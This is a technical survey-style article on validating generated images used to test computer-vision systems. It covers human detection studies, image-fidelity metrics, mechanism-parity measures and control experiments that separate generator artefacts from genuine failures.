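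The third column gives the researchers' labels for the 218 generated images that fewer than 80 per cent of answers identified. The last column gives participants' explanations, which a language model sorted into themes. The two columns describe different sets of images, but the gap for functional faults is large. Participants seem to have looked mostly at faces and hands, while many functional faults were in objects away from the main subject. A rater who checks only for a teddy bear may likewise miss a distorted chair behind it, though the classifier processes both.

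The share of generated images that participants identified rose from 72 per cent after one second of viewing to 77 per cent after five and 82 per cent after 20. For photographs, accuracy stopped improving at about five seconds. Unlimited time helped most with functional faults, raising accuracy by 18 percentage points over one second of viewing, compared with 11 for anatomical and stylistic faults. Raters who hurry through a survey will probably overestimate how realistic generated images are.

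Kamali and colleagues write that generated images become easier to detect as scenes become more complex, but average accuracy did not rise steadily with complexity. It was 72.7 per cent for portraits, 77.2 for full figures, 76.2 for posed groups and 73.4 for groups in unposed scenes, barely higher than for portraits. Portraits were over-represented among the most convincing images, but accuracy on real photographs was also lowest for portraits, so part of the difference comes from the type of picture, whether real or generated.

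The researchers chose the 450 images from more than 3,000, and the averages exclude images that raters identified correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. To measure the effect of this selection, they generated 482 new images from 39 of their prompts without selecting among them. The hand-picked images were harder to detect than 84 per cent of the new ones. Attractive examples in a paper are therefore weak evidence of how realistic a whole test set is, and raters should see a random sample.

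### Newer generators and different raters

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that generated content has become harder to distinguish from real content since January 2025. Recent experiments with still images don't show a steady trend, partly because researchers selected the images differently. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used 120 deliberately difficult pictures, which 165 people classified with 54 per cent accuracy. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) used portraits from the newer ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, and 1,664 people averaged 85.2 per cent accuracy.

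Kim and Kim also found that people using computers scored 3.65 points higher than people using phones. On phones, accuracy fell by about 0.6 points per year of age. Participants chose their own devices, so the screen may not explain the whole difference. Still, testers who need raters to notice small details should at least record which device each rater used.

Training can also change how raters judge images. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 American intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson on artefacts. Their accuracy on a selection of the 2024 images rose by 9 points from 72 per cent. Most of the gain came from real photographs, on which accuracy rose by 14.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.7 to 27.7). A tester who improved in this way would wrongly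 reject fewer good images.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested how well 524 people could detect faces made by five generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5. Accuracy depended strongly on the generator, but faces from newer models weren't always harder to detect. The artefacts also differed, with overly smooth skin in more than half of the Stable Diffusion images examined and at most a fifth of those from GPT-5. Each of five annotators labelled images from only one generator, so a strict annotator could have made that generator look worse, although a co-author reviewed all the labels. These results come from faces and may not apply to street scenes or household objects.

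Guo and colleagues found previously unreported small oval and diamond-shaped patterns in the skin of faces generated by StyleGAN3, a GAN. The patterns are obvious when magnified but hard to see at normal size, so a rater who looks at the whole face would probably miss them.

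## Automatic measures of whether a generated image can stand in for a real one

Paying people to check every image is impractical when a test set has tens of thousands, so most testers filter images automatically. Different measures compare a generated image with its original, a collection of photographs, its prompt, or a map of where the objects should be. None can detect a fault that doesn't affect the comparison it makes.

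### Pixels, features, text and masks

The oldest measures compare two images pixel by pixel. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference in brightness, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses it in decibels, with higher values for closer images:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

If an editor erases a 20 × 50 pixel pedestrian from a 512 × 512 frame, changing each of those pixels by 100 brightness levels out of 255, the PSNR is about 32 decibels. Darkening the whole frame by 50 levels instead, with the pedestrian left in place, gives a PSNR of about 14 decibels. A tester who required at least 20 decibels would therefore keep the frame without the pedestrian and discard the darkened one.

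The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the average brightness $\mu$, the variance $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ of two images $x$ and $y$, usually in small windows:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ keep the ratio stable. An even change in brightness lowers SSIM less than a change in edges or textures does. But adding snow should change edges and textures, so a low SSIM may only mean that the edit worked. LPIPS compares features that a neural network extracts from matching patches instead of the patches' pixels. *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (2026) uses LPIPS alongside other measures.

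FID doesn't need an original. It uses features from Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet. If the features of the photographs have mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and those of the generated images have $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$, then, as *CLUE* (2025) writes it,

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. FID describes a whole set, so a tester can't use it to decide which images to discard.

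FID can also improve without better images. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, reduced FID substantially by matching how often Inception assigned each class to the generated and the real images. They also describe a GAN pre-trained on ImageNet that matched a stronger GAN's FID, although people rated its images worse. *Glauber Generative Model* (2024) adds that FID depends on the filter used to resize the images for Inception. For medical images, which look very different from ImageNet's, *CLUE* retrained Inception on the kind of images it studied.

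CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) bases it on the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the text, multiplied by 2.5. A high score may confirm that the snow requested in a prompt has appeared, but it is little help in judging a pedestrian the prompt doesn't mention.

Segmentation measures come closest to checking whether the original label still fits the generated image. A network labels every pixel of the generated image, and the tester compares the result with the labels of the original, either for all classes or only for the one that matters to the task. The network's mistakes carry over into the check. Even the road check by Baresi and colleagues, with a reported false-positive rate as low as 3 per cent, accepts some altered roads.

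### How well the measures predict errors

Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, compared 13 measures with the behaviour of two driving systems. They used two GANs, pix2pix and CycleGAN, to make simulator images look real, and saved each GAN at three stages of training. Every translated image had a matching photograph. The systems were YOLOv3, which detected vehicles in about 1,000 street scenes, and DAVE-2, which steered a model car in 197 indoor scenes.

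The table shows how selected measures correlated with the system's error relative to its error on the photographs. The ranges cover the six saved GANs. PSNR and SSIM rise with similarity, so they should correlate negatively with this relative error if they are useful, while the segmentation measures rise with disagreement and should correlate positively.

| Measure | Vehicle detection | Lane keeping |
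|---|---|---|
| PSNR | −0.09 to 0.35 | −0.45 to −0.08 |
| SSIM | −0.03 to 0.26 | −0.39 to −0.03 |
| Segmentation, all relevant classes | −0.09 to 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.20 |
| Segmentation, only vehicles or only road | 0.15 to 0.57 | 0.31 to 0.44 |

Images that matched the photographs more closely caused smaller errors in lane keeping but larger errors in vehicle detection with pix2pix. Only the segmentation measure restricted to a single class correlated with the errors in the expected direction every time, and Lambertenghi and Stocco had to fine-tune a segmentation network for each task to compute it. Even its best correlation, 0.57, accounts for only about a third of the variation in the errors. Diffusion edits may also fail in different ways from GAN translations.

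The single-class measure did worse when Lambertenghi and Stocco checked whether the parts of the image that most influenced the system's output were the vehicles or the road. For vehicle detection, the more the masks differed, the closer the system's attention was to the vehicles. A measure can therefore predict the size of an error without showing what the system based its answer on.

### Three filters that disagree

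*Semantic Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Testing using Generative AI* (Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas, 2023) introduced GenFuzzer, which replaces the main object in a photograph. A segmentation network marks the object, a program changes its name in the caption, and Stable Diffusion inpaints the new object. In the paper's example, a dog in sunglasses on the back seat of a car becomes a panda. GenFuzzer keeps only the images that activate parts of the classifier that earlier tests did not reach.

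The filters are SSIM (at least 0.6), CLIP agreement (at least 0.8) and FID (at most 0.2), with the last two rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The table shows the percentage of edits that passed each filter.

| Photographs | Edits | SSIM | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals from COCO | 2,750 | 49.4 | 92.0 | 58.0 |
| Leaves | 1,260 | 58.5 | 89.0 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,800 | 28.9 | 8.1 | 20.6 |

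At least 43 per cent of the COCO edits passed FID but failed SSIM. On CIFAR-10, SSIM was more lenient than FID. These results depend largely on where Missaoui and colleagues set the thresholds, and they report no human check that would show which filter was right. The CLIP figure for CIFAR-10 is also uncertain, because the 226 accepted images would be 12.6 per cent of 1,800.

SSIM is a poor choice for this task because it compares the panda with the dog it replaced, and so penalises the intended change. A strict threshold favours small objects and replacements that resemble the original, which are the least informative edits. GenFuzzer also applies FID to a single photograph and its edit. One image has no covariance, so unless the program splits it into parts, the formula reduces to the squared distance between two feature vectors, which also penalises the change of animal. CLIP avoids this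 problem by comparing the result with the new caption. Missaoui and colleagues take a high CLIP score as evidence of photorealism, but a convincing drawing of a panda could also score well.

### Combining measures with a few human labels

*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) presents HiL-TV, a method that calculates 13 measures for each pair of original and edited images instead of relying on one. People label some pairs as valid or invalid, and a simple classifier, such as a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), learns to predict the labels from the measures. The program accepts every prediction above a set confidence. People then label a random few of the remaining pairs, the classifier trains again, and the cycle repeats until no pairs are left. This is a form of active learning, in which the program selects the examples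 for people to label.

The main test used photographs of power-grid equipment in South Korea. A company that searches such photographs for defects had used InstructPix2Pix to add rain, fog and snow at three strengths, to prepare its system for Canada. Two trained labellers looked for distortions and invented objects. Company experts then checked that a cracked insulator was still cracked and an intact one still intact. Only 54.2 per cent of the 6,493 pairs were valid. In a public set of 1,574 small CIFAR-10 images with changes such as altered brightness or contrast, 80.7 per cent were valid.

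No measure worked equally well on both sets. The cosine similarity of features from a pre-trained network correlated with validity at 0.78 on the power-grid images and 0.01 on CIFAR-10. Visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much visual information two images share, had correlations of 0.70 and 0.15. The reconstruction error of an autoencoder, which Riccio and Tonella had used to detect invalid images, had a correlation of only 0.02 on the power-grid set.

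HiL-TV reached 96 per cent accuracy on the power-grid images when people labelled 19.5 per cent of them, and 99 per cent when they labelled 43 per cent. To reach the same accuracies on CIFAR-10, people had to label 48.8 and 82.1 per cent of the images. These accuracies include the images that people labelled, which were always correct because the experiment took the human answers from the reference labels. At 99 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 5.6 per cent of the program's own decisions were wrong. The power-grid set was also easier than real use, because Ghobari and colleagues had removed the roughly 13 per cent of images on which the two labellers disagreed.

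They report an average accuracy at least 12.9 per cent higher than that of two earlier methods given the same amount of human labelling, one using only VIF and the other only the autoencoder. This figure is the sum of 7.5 per cent for active learning and 5.4 per cent for using several measures. But in the detailed results, 5.4 per cent is the gain in precision over the VIF method, and the gain in accuracy is 4.6 per cent, which would make the total about 12.1 per cent. It is also unclear whether the accuracy in this comparison includes the images that people labelled during the cycle. If it does, part of the gain from active learning comes directly from the human labels.

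### Finding what the system relied on

A driving system can give the same output for a photograph and its generated counterpart but base it on different objects. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fidelity*, imagine a system that steers left by the same angle for both images, because of a pedestrian in the real one and a road sign in the synthetic one. The generated image would then be a poor substitute, because moving the pedestrian could change the steering on the road but not in the test.

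The group, based mainly at the University of Warwick, uses the term mechanism parity for agreement in the evidence behind an output. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, measure it by searching for the smallest change to an image that shifts the system's output. Starting from the image $x$, the search adjusts a copy $x'$ to minimise

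$$\big(s(x')-s^*\big)^2 + w\,\text{mean}|x'-x| + \lambda\,\text{TV}(x')$$

Here $s$ summarises the output in one number, either the predicted steering value or the average probability that a pixel belongs to the road or a lane line. The target $s^*$ differs by 0.1 from the system's output for $x$. The second term penalises changes to the image, and the third, called total variation, penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. After 60 or 80 steps, the program selects the version with the smallest average change among those that achieved at least 80 per cent of the desired shift.

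The decisive map $M(x)$ records how much each pixel changed. Safaei and colleagues average it over a 16 × 16 grid and compare the maps of the real image $x_r$ and the synthetic image $x_s$:

$$\text{DFF} = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{p=1}^{256}\big(M_p(x_r)-M_p(x_s)\big)^2$$

DFF stands for decisive-feature fidelity, but it is a distance, so lower values mean closer agreement.

To find out which parts of the scene account for the distance, they use a segmentation network to assign each grid cell to a class, such as road, sky or pole. The importance of class $k$ is the average of the map over its $A_k$ cells:

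$$c_k(x) = \frac{1}{A_k}\sum_{p \,\in\, k} M_p(x)$$

If $c_k$ is higher for the synthetic image, class $k$ is more decisive in that image than in the real one. A second distance, C-DFF, is the squared difference in $c_k$ averaged over all classes. The $c_k$ values for small objects are unreliable because these objects occupy few cells.

### Ten generators and three systems

The experiment used KITTI, a collection of real driving recordings, and Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates some of them in computer graphics with the same camera path. Safaei and colleagues trained ten ControlNet generators to turn a segmentation map into the matching Virtual KITTI frame. One learned only to reproduce that frame. Each of the other nine also had to match the real photograph in one driving system's output, in DFF or in C-DFF, which made three generators for each of three systems. The systems were a steering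 network and the two parts of YOLOP, a driving-perception network, that find the drivable area and the lane lines. The weights of all three systems stayed fixed.

The main test used 96 frames from three scenes, and a repeat used 60 frames from two scenes that the generators had not been trained on. The table gives rank correlations. If similar outputs meant similar evidence, the correlations in the first two columns would be strongly negative. The last column compares DFF with the same distance calculated using another explanation method, which uses the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel.

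| System | Output agreement and DFF, main scenes (95% interval) | Output agreement and DFF, new scenes | DFF and the other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.22 (0.10 to 0.34) | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 (−0.26 to −0.01) | −0.05 | 0.87 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 (−0.19 to 0.02) | −0.02 | 0.11 |

Output agreement predicted DFF poorly, and for steering in the main scenes the correlation was the opposite of what was expected. LPIPS and the similarity of the systems' internal features did little better, with correlations between −0.22 and 0.22.

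One possible reason is that the systems often reach similar outputs from different evidence. Another is that DFF is noisy, which would weaken every correlation with it. Noise is hard to rule out for steering and lane lines, where the two explanation methods barely agree. The drivable-area results better support the first reason, because the methods agree there and output agreement is still almost unrelated to DFF. For that system, however, appearance was related to DFF, with SSIM showing a correlation of −0.41 in the new scenes.

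A weak correlation between the appearance measures (SSIM and LPIPS) and DFF is partly to be expected, because they used different reference images. SSIM and LPIPS compared each generated image with the rendered Virtual KITTI frame, while DFF compared it with the photograph. An image can match the rendered frame exactly and still differ from the photograph in ways that affect the system.

Safaei and colleagues also counted the cases where an image looked faithful but differed inside the system. They ranked all 2,880 combinations of frame, generator and system, and found 426 (14.8 per cent) with a good combined rank for SSIM and output agreement but a poor rank for DFF or C-DFF. If the two rankings were unrelated, about 389 (13.5 per cent) would meet this rule by chance. They report the excess as statistically significant, but their test appears to treat ten generated versions of one frame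 as independent.

The selected cases were ranked only relative to the other images, so their outputs also didn't necessarily match. On a scale from 0 to 1, output agreement averaged 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for the drivable area and 0.12 for lane lines. The lane-line case that Safaei and colleagues chose as an illustration has an agreement of 0.20, so it is a weak example of the right output for the wrong reason.

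### A planted cue

A lack of correlation can't show that DFF responds when a system uses different evidence. To test this, Safaei and colleagues made two copies of the steering network. They trained one to read the steering angle from the brightness of a small patch in the image's top left corner, and the other to ignore the patch and use the road. On 60 new frames, they set the patch's brightness to match the original network's answer. Both copies then had the same agreement score with the original, 0.66, so output agreement couldn't distinguish them.

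DFF could tell the two copies of the network apart. The distance from the original network was $4.9\times10^{-4}$ for the copy that used the patch and $2.3\times10^{-4}$ for the copy that used the road. The patch also had 3.5 times its proportional share of the decisive map for the copy that used the patch, and 0.7 times for the copy that used the road.

But the patch covered only 4.9 per cent of the frame, so 3.5 times its share is about 17 per cent of the map. The remaining 83 per cent fell on pixels that the copy hardly used. The distance between two networks that both relied on the road was $2.3\times10^{-4}$, about the same as the average steering distance for the plainest generator, $2.4\times10^{-4}$. A distance of that size therefore does not clearly show that the system has switched to different evidence.

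The control changed the network and kept the image the same, which is the reverse of a tester's situation. Safaei and colleagues couldn't build a similar control for the two YOLOP systems. In an early attempt, they planted a misleading cue in the generated images but found no significant response, which they attribute to using a simplified version of the search.

### Tuning generators to reduce the distance

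If DFF measures a fault in the generator, developers could train the generator to reduce it. In the 2025 study, Safaei and colleagues reported that a small network that adjusted settings such as the guidance scale, contrast and blur lowered DFF on average for all three systems.

The 2026 study retrained the ControlNet weights instead, and none of the nine tuned generators had a significantly lower DFF or C-DFF than the plain one. The three tuned for steering produced badly degraded images, with an average SSIM of about 0.25 compared with 0.59. With 96 frames, the experiment could have missed a small improvement. Safaei and colleagues can't say whether the difference from the earlier result comes from the retraining or from the stricter evaluation. The training also used a shortened search with a larger target shift, so the generators were tuned for a slightly different quantity from the one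 the evaluation measured.

The paper limits its claims to single-camera frames from one benchmark and to the ten generators and three systems tested. It recommends DFF, which takes about one second per map, for screening but not for ranking generators. A large distance is a reason to inspect a case or reject it as evidence, but a small one removes only one of several doubts and does not establish that the system is safe.

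The measure is also best suited to copies of real scenes. When snow covers the lane markings, a good driving system should rely on other parts of the image, so a large distance from the sunny original is not necessarily a fault. For such deliberate changes, the 2025 study suggests checking whether the evidence stays stable across a series of controlled edits, or stays within an acceptable range, instead of requiring it to match one photograph.

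## Control experiments that separate generation artefacts from real failures

*ImageNet-E* (2023), a benchmark of edited ImageNet photographs, reports that a small change of background lowers classifiers' accuracy by 9.23 per cent on average. A drop measured on edited images can have up to four sources:

$$D = D_{\text{change}} + D_{\text{generator}} + D_{\text{stray}} + D_{\text{label}}$$

The tester wants to know $D_{\text{change}}$, the effect of the new background alone. $D_{\text{generator}}$ is the effect of passing the photograph through the generator, which re-renders even the parts it should keep. $D_{\text{generator}}$ can be negative, because some generated images are easier to recognise than photographs. $D_{\text{stray}}$ comes from changes nobody requested, such as the new clothes LANCE gave the woman in the miniskirt photograph. $D_{\text{label}}$ comes from images that no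 longer show the labelled object, on which a correct answer counts as an error.

### Regenerating the photograph without the edit

Suppose a classifier labels 90 per cent of a set of photographs correctly. When the tester passes the same photographs through the editor without requesting a change, accuracy falls to 84 per cent. When the editor adds snow, accuracy is 70 per cent. If the two effects add, the editor itself causes 6 points of the 20-point drop and the snow causes the other 14.

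Those 14 points still include the effects of stray changes and wrong labels. If raters find that 3 per cent of the snowy images no longer show the labelled object, and the classifier got all of these wrong, its accuracy on the rest is 70/0.97, or 72.2 per cent. The 14 points then shrink to about 12.

Whether the effects add depends on a number the tester doesn't have, the accuracy on real photographs of the same scenes in snow:

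| | Without snow | With snow |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 90% | unknown |
| Generated image | 84% | 70% |

If the missing figure is 76 per cent, snow lowers accuracy by 14 points in both rows and the subtraction is right. If it is 82, real snow lowers accuracy by only 8 points, and the other 6 come from snow and regeneration occurring together. This could happen if the generator blurs fine detail that the classifier needs only when snow hides an object's outline. If the figure is 72, real snow lowers accuracy by 18 points. That would happen if the same photographs fail under either snow or regeneration, because regeneration would already have caused some of the errors that snow would have caused.

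The control also has to use the same settings as the edit, above all the same guidance scale, because inversion errors grow with it.

Regenerating images without editing them hardly affected the classifiers in LANCE, and two studies of other kinds of images found similar results. In *PRISM* (2025), which edits medical images, the classifier's raw scores barely changed after inversion and regeneration, although the generator garbled small text. In *DiffEx* (2025), classifiers correctly labelled 99.5 per cent of regenerated portraits, and 100 and 95 per cent of regenerated images from two sets of cell microscopy images. *DiffEx* takes this as a sign that the generator adds no adversarial artefacts. But the 95 per cent means little without the accuracy on the original cell images, and a generator that copies an image well may still introduce artefacts when it edits one.

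*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports a larger effect. Its main experiments remove an object from a picture and measure how a vision-language model's answer changes. For the control, the same editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, was instructed to preserve the content of 500 pictures. The vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to decide whether a sentence followed from the picture, contradicted it or did neither. The table shows how often its answer changed.

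| | Nothing removed | Object removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, then explanation | 3.6% | 9.4% | 5.8 points |
| Explanation first, then answer | 8.0% | 13.8% | 5.8 points |

The whole difference between the two prompts is already there when the editor removes nothing. Without this control, the model would seem more sensitive to missing objects when it explains itself first. Removal also adds almost the same amount to the shift in the model's probabilities with each prompt (0.061 and 0.060), measured as half the sum of the absolute changes across the possible answers.

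Assuming the effects are additive, regeneration accounts for 38 per cent of the changed answers with the first prompt and 58 per cent with the second. Its true share may be higher, because the control removes nothing and so lacks any traces left by filling the hole where an object was. Removing an object that is irrelevant to the question would be a closer control. The study sorts its removals by relevance, as judged by a language model, but treats this analysis as exploratory. It also warns that the controls don't prove that any individual edit is free of artefacts.

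*DDxBasis* (2026), a method for explaining medical classifiers, compares every edited image with the regenerated version of the original, so inversion errors don't count as effects of the edit. This is a good default for paired edits, but the tester should also report how much performance changes between the original images and their regenerated versions. If regeneration alone lowers performance by 20 points, the regenerated images are very unlike the classifier's usual input, and even a clean comparison between two generated images may not apply to photographs.

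*DDxBasis* also makes edits in a random direction, of the same size as the intended edit. If these random edits change the classifier's output as much as the intended edit does, the classifier is responding to change in general rather than to the attribute under test.

Testers who steer a generator with the classifier can run a similar control by replacing the classifier with an untrained network. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) did this with a method that alters images until a classifier's prediction changes, then checks with independent classifiers whether the class has really changed. An untrained network has learned nothing about the classes, so steering with it should not change them. Yet almost 20 per cent of the images had switched class according to the independent classifiers. The figure for most trained networks was well below 50 per cent, so a good part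 of those switches may also be unrelated to what the network had learned.

### Swapping the generator

A failure caused by one generator's artefacts should disappear when a different generator makes the same images. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, 2026) applied this control to its own claim about vision-language models.

They removed objects one at a time from 307 photographs, using the diffusion-based editor Nano Banana 2, which gave 1,306 edited scenes. Nineteen models described each original and edited scene in one sentence, five times over, and about ten people described each as well. An object's importance is the amount by which its removal changes the descriptions:

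$$\text{importance} = 1 - \text{average cosine similarity of descriptions before and after}$$

Two groups of people agreed on the most important object in 73 per cent of scenes, while the models agreed with people in 57 to 65 per cent. Compared with people, the models gave more weight to large, central and high-contrast objects and less weight to whether an object was a person.

The editor could have produced this result by leaving traces that affect models but that people don't notice. To test this, Wen and colleagues remade all 1,306 scenes with MAT, a GAN-based inpainting model, and reran the 19 models. The gap remained statistically significant, and so did the general pattern of over- and underweighted objects.

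This makes a quirk of Nano Banana 2 an unlikely explanation, but it is weaker evidence against faults that the two generators share. Both worked from the same masks, and both had to generate more background when the missing object was large. Wen and colleagues note that inpainters such as MAT often leave artefacts when the mask is large. If models react to such artefacts more than people do, they will seem too sensitive to object size with either generator.

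Wen and colleagues describe no new human responses to the MAT scenes, so the second test seems to compare models' responses to MAT's images with people's responses to Nano Banana 2's. That mismatch alone could lower the agreement.

They also checked for stray changes by calculating the peak signal-to-noise ratio over only the pixels outside the mask. This ratio had a correlation of −0.17 with the size of the removed object, so large removals disturbed the rest of the picture only slightly more than small ones. If stray changes drove the descriptions, less disturbed backgrounds should go with more similar descriptions. For people, they went with slightly less similar ones, and 18 of the 19 models didn't differ significantly from people. Stray changes are therefore a poor explanation of the size effect, although a pixel average can miss a small change that matters, such as a different word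 on a sign.

A failure that disappears after switching generators may still be real. The second generator may be unable to draw the condition that triggers the failure, or may draw a milder version of it. The tester first has to check that both generators carried out the edit equally often.

### Training a classifier to recognise generated images

If no classifier can tell generated images from real ones, the generated images would seem to contain no artefacts for the system under test to react to. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2025) relies on this argument. To test whether a chest X-ray classifier's diagnosis depends on the patient's self-reported race, it uses a diffusion model to regenerate an X-ray as if the patient belonged to another racial group.

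For each combination of original and target group, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-101 to separate 2,500 real X-rays of the target group from 2,500 generated ones, keeping a tenth of the images for the final test. They measured the AUC, the probability that the network gives a random generated image a higher "generated" score than a random real one, which is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC was 0.51 or 0.52 when the generator kept the patient's group and 0.54 to 0.58 when it changed the group. They regard results near chance as strong evidence that the generator adds no detectable artefacts.

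An AUC near 0.5 leaves more room for artefacts than it appears to. Suppose a share $a$ of the generated images contains an obvious artefact and the others are indistinguishable from real ones. Then

$$\text{AUC} = a + \frac{1-a}{2} = \frac{1+a}{2}$$

If 16 per cent of the images had the artefact, a tester would measure an AUC of 0.58. Even an AUC of 0.525 would mean that 5 per cent of the images had it, enough to lower accuracy by 5 points if the system failed on all of them. With about 250 test images of each kind, the standard error of the AUC is roughly 0.026, so a true value of 0.56 could be measured as 0.51.

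The network may also have failed to learn a difference that exists. It had 4,000 training images, whereas the system under test may have learned from hundreds of thousands and may react to quite different features. One check is to plant a faint known pattern in a small share of the images and see whether the network detects it.

Ma and colleagues used only X-rays of healthy patients for this test, so that disease would not confound the comparison. The test would therefore miss an artefact that appears only when the generator redraws a diseased lung, which matters because the audited classifiers diagnose disease. The test also does not check labels, so flawless X-rays attached to the wrong diagnoses would still give an AUC of 0.5.

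Results also depend on the form of the detector's input. Yamaguchi and Fukuda (2023), in *On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets*, trained detectors on small CIFAR-10 images, using either pixels or frequencies as input. The table gives the detectors' accuracy in percent, where 50 is chance.

| Generator | Pixels | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3, a GAN | 89.6 | 53.6 |
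| EDM, a diffusion model | 56.2 | 58.9 |

A tester who checked only frequencies would have passed StyleGAN3, although the other detector recognised nine in ten of its images as generated. Other detectors use neither form directly. DIRE, which *AEROBLADE* (2024) describes and analyses, inverts an image with a diffusion model, regenerates it and compares the result with the original. It assumes that a diffusion model reproduces generated images more accurately than photographs. Images that an ordinary ResNet classifies as real may well fail this test.

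A detector score far above chance doesn't settle whether artefacts caused the failures either, because the detector may rely on a trace, such as a difference in file compression, that has no effect on the system under test. Such a score is a reason to run the other controls. Regenerating the images without the edit is the most direct way to find out whether the trace affects the system.

### Finding the same condition in real photographs

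Testing on real photographs of the condition avoids the generator altogether and provides an estimate of the figure missing from the table of snowy scenes. Unlike paired edits, photographs with and without snow also differ in place, traffic and light. But a diffusion model doesn't cause these differences, so if accuracy drops by similar amounts on edited images and in real snow, an artefact is a less likely explanation for the drop on edited images.

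The number of photographs limits what the comparison can show. Suppose a classifier gets 90 per cent right without snow and 76 per cent with it. With 100 photographs of each kind, the 14-point drop has a standard error of about 5 points, small enough to establish that there is a drop. With 30 of each, the standard error is nearly 10 points. Repeated recordings of the same route in summer and winter would help, since they hold the streets constant.

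Repeating a test on real photographs can change its conclusion in either direction. Most of the failures that Wiles and colleagues checked didn't recur on photographs, while Metzen and colleagues found an error on photographs of minivans that had barely appeared on the generated images.

A matching drop still doesn't guarantee a matching cause, which is what measures of mechanism parity try to check.

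### Why generated images can be too easy

Two studies of training data help to explain how artefacts hide failures. Yamaguchi and Fukuda used partial noising to regenerate CIFAR-10 photographs from different steps out of 100. They then trained a ResNet-18 classifier on each set of results and tested it on real photographs:

| Step from which the model regenerated the training images | Accuracy on photographs |
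|---|---|
| 0 (photographs) | 89.5% |
| 30 | 88.8% |
| 50 | 87.4% |
| 70 | 85.8% |
| 100 (fully generated) | 84.2% |

The fully generated images are the same kind that the detectors could hardly recognise as generated. They had still lost some information useful for classification, which lowered classification performance by 5.4 points.

To find out what, Yamaguchi and Fukuda gave the regenerated images to a classifier trained on real ones and measured the entropy of its answers:

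$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j} p_{ij}\log p_{ij}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability it gives to class $j$ for image $i$. Entropy is low when the classifier puts nearly all its confidence in one class. It fell as the regeneration started from noisier images, and the classifier's internal features for these images clustered near the centre of each class. The likely reason lies in the sampling procedure, since every denoising step moves the picture towards more probable images. The fresh noise at each step counteracts this, but apparently not completely. A diffusion model therefore tends to turn an unusual truck into a more typical one.

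In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap with text-to-image models. They generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes with thirteen models released between 2022 and 2025, using only the class name as the prompt. They trained a ResNet-50 on each set and tested it on photographs and on new images from the same generator. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the sets.

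| Training images | Tested on photographs | Tested on the same generator |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 73.0 | |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Lumina 2.0 (2025) | 24.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9 | 97.9 |

Newer models follow prompts better but generally produced worse training data, although Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than the older Stable Diffusion XL (30.5 per cent). An object detector trained on Qwen-Image's pictures also did far worse on photographs, with an average precision of 3.1, compared with 69.5 on other Qwen-Image pictures.

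These experiments train on generated images, whereas a tester usually has a system trained on photographs. The result still matters for testing, because 97.9 per cent means that Qwen-Image draws the 200 classes so distinctly that almost any image is easy to classify. The images lack the variation that makes photographs hard, so a test set made the same way can't show how a system copes with it. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on photographs, and the generated images were relatively easy for them. The 9.9 per cent is not an estimate of any system's error rate, because a network trained only on generated images can rely on cues that exist nowhere else, such as a background the generator always puts behind a given object. A network trained on photographs has never learned those cues.

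Two quantities, density and coverage, were used to measure the loss of variety. Density counts how many generated images lie close to real ones in CLIP's feature space, and coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image nearby. Many of the poorer sets had high density and low coverage, meaning that the images clustered around a few typical examples. Detailed captions taken from real photographs improved coverage considerably. Testers who use short prompts, as the ImageNet-D team did, therefore get the least variety from these models.

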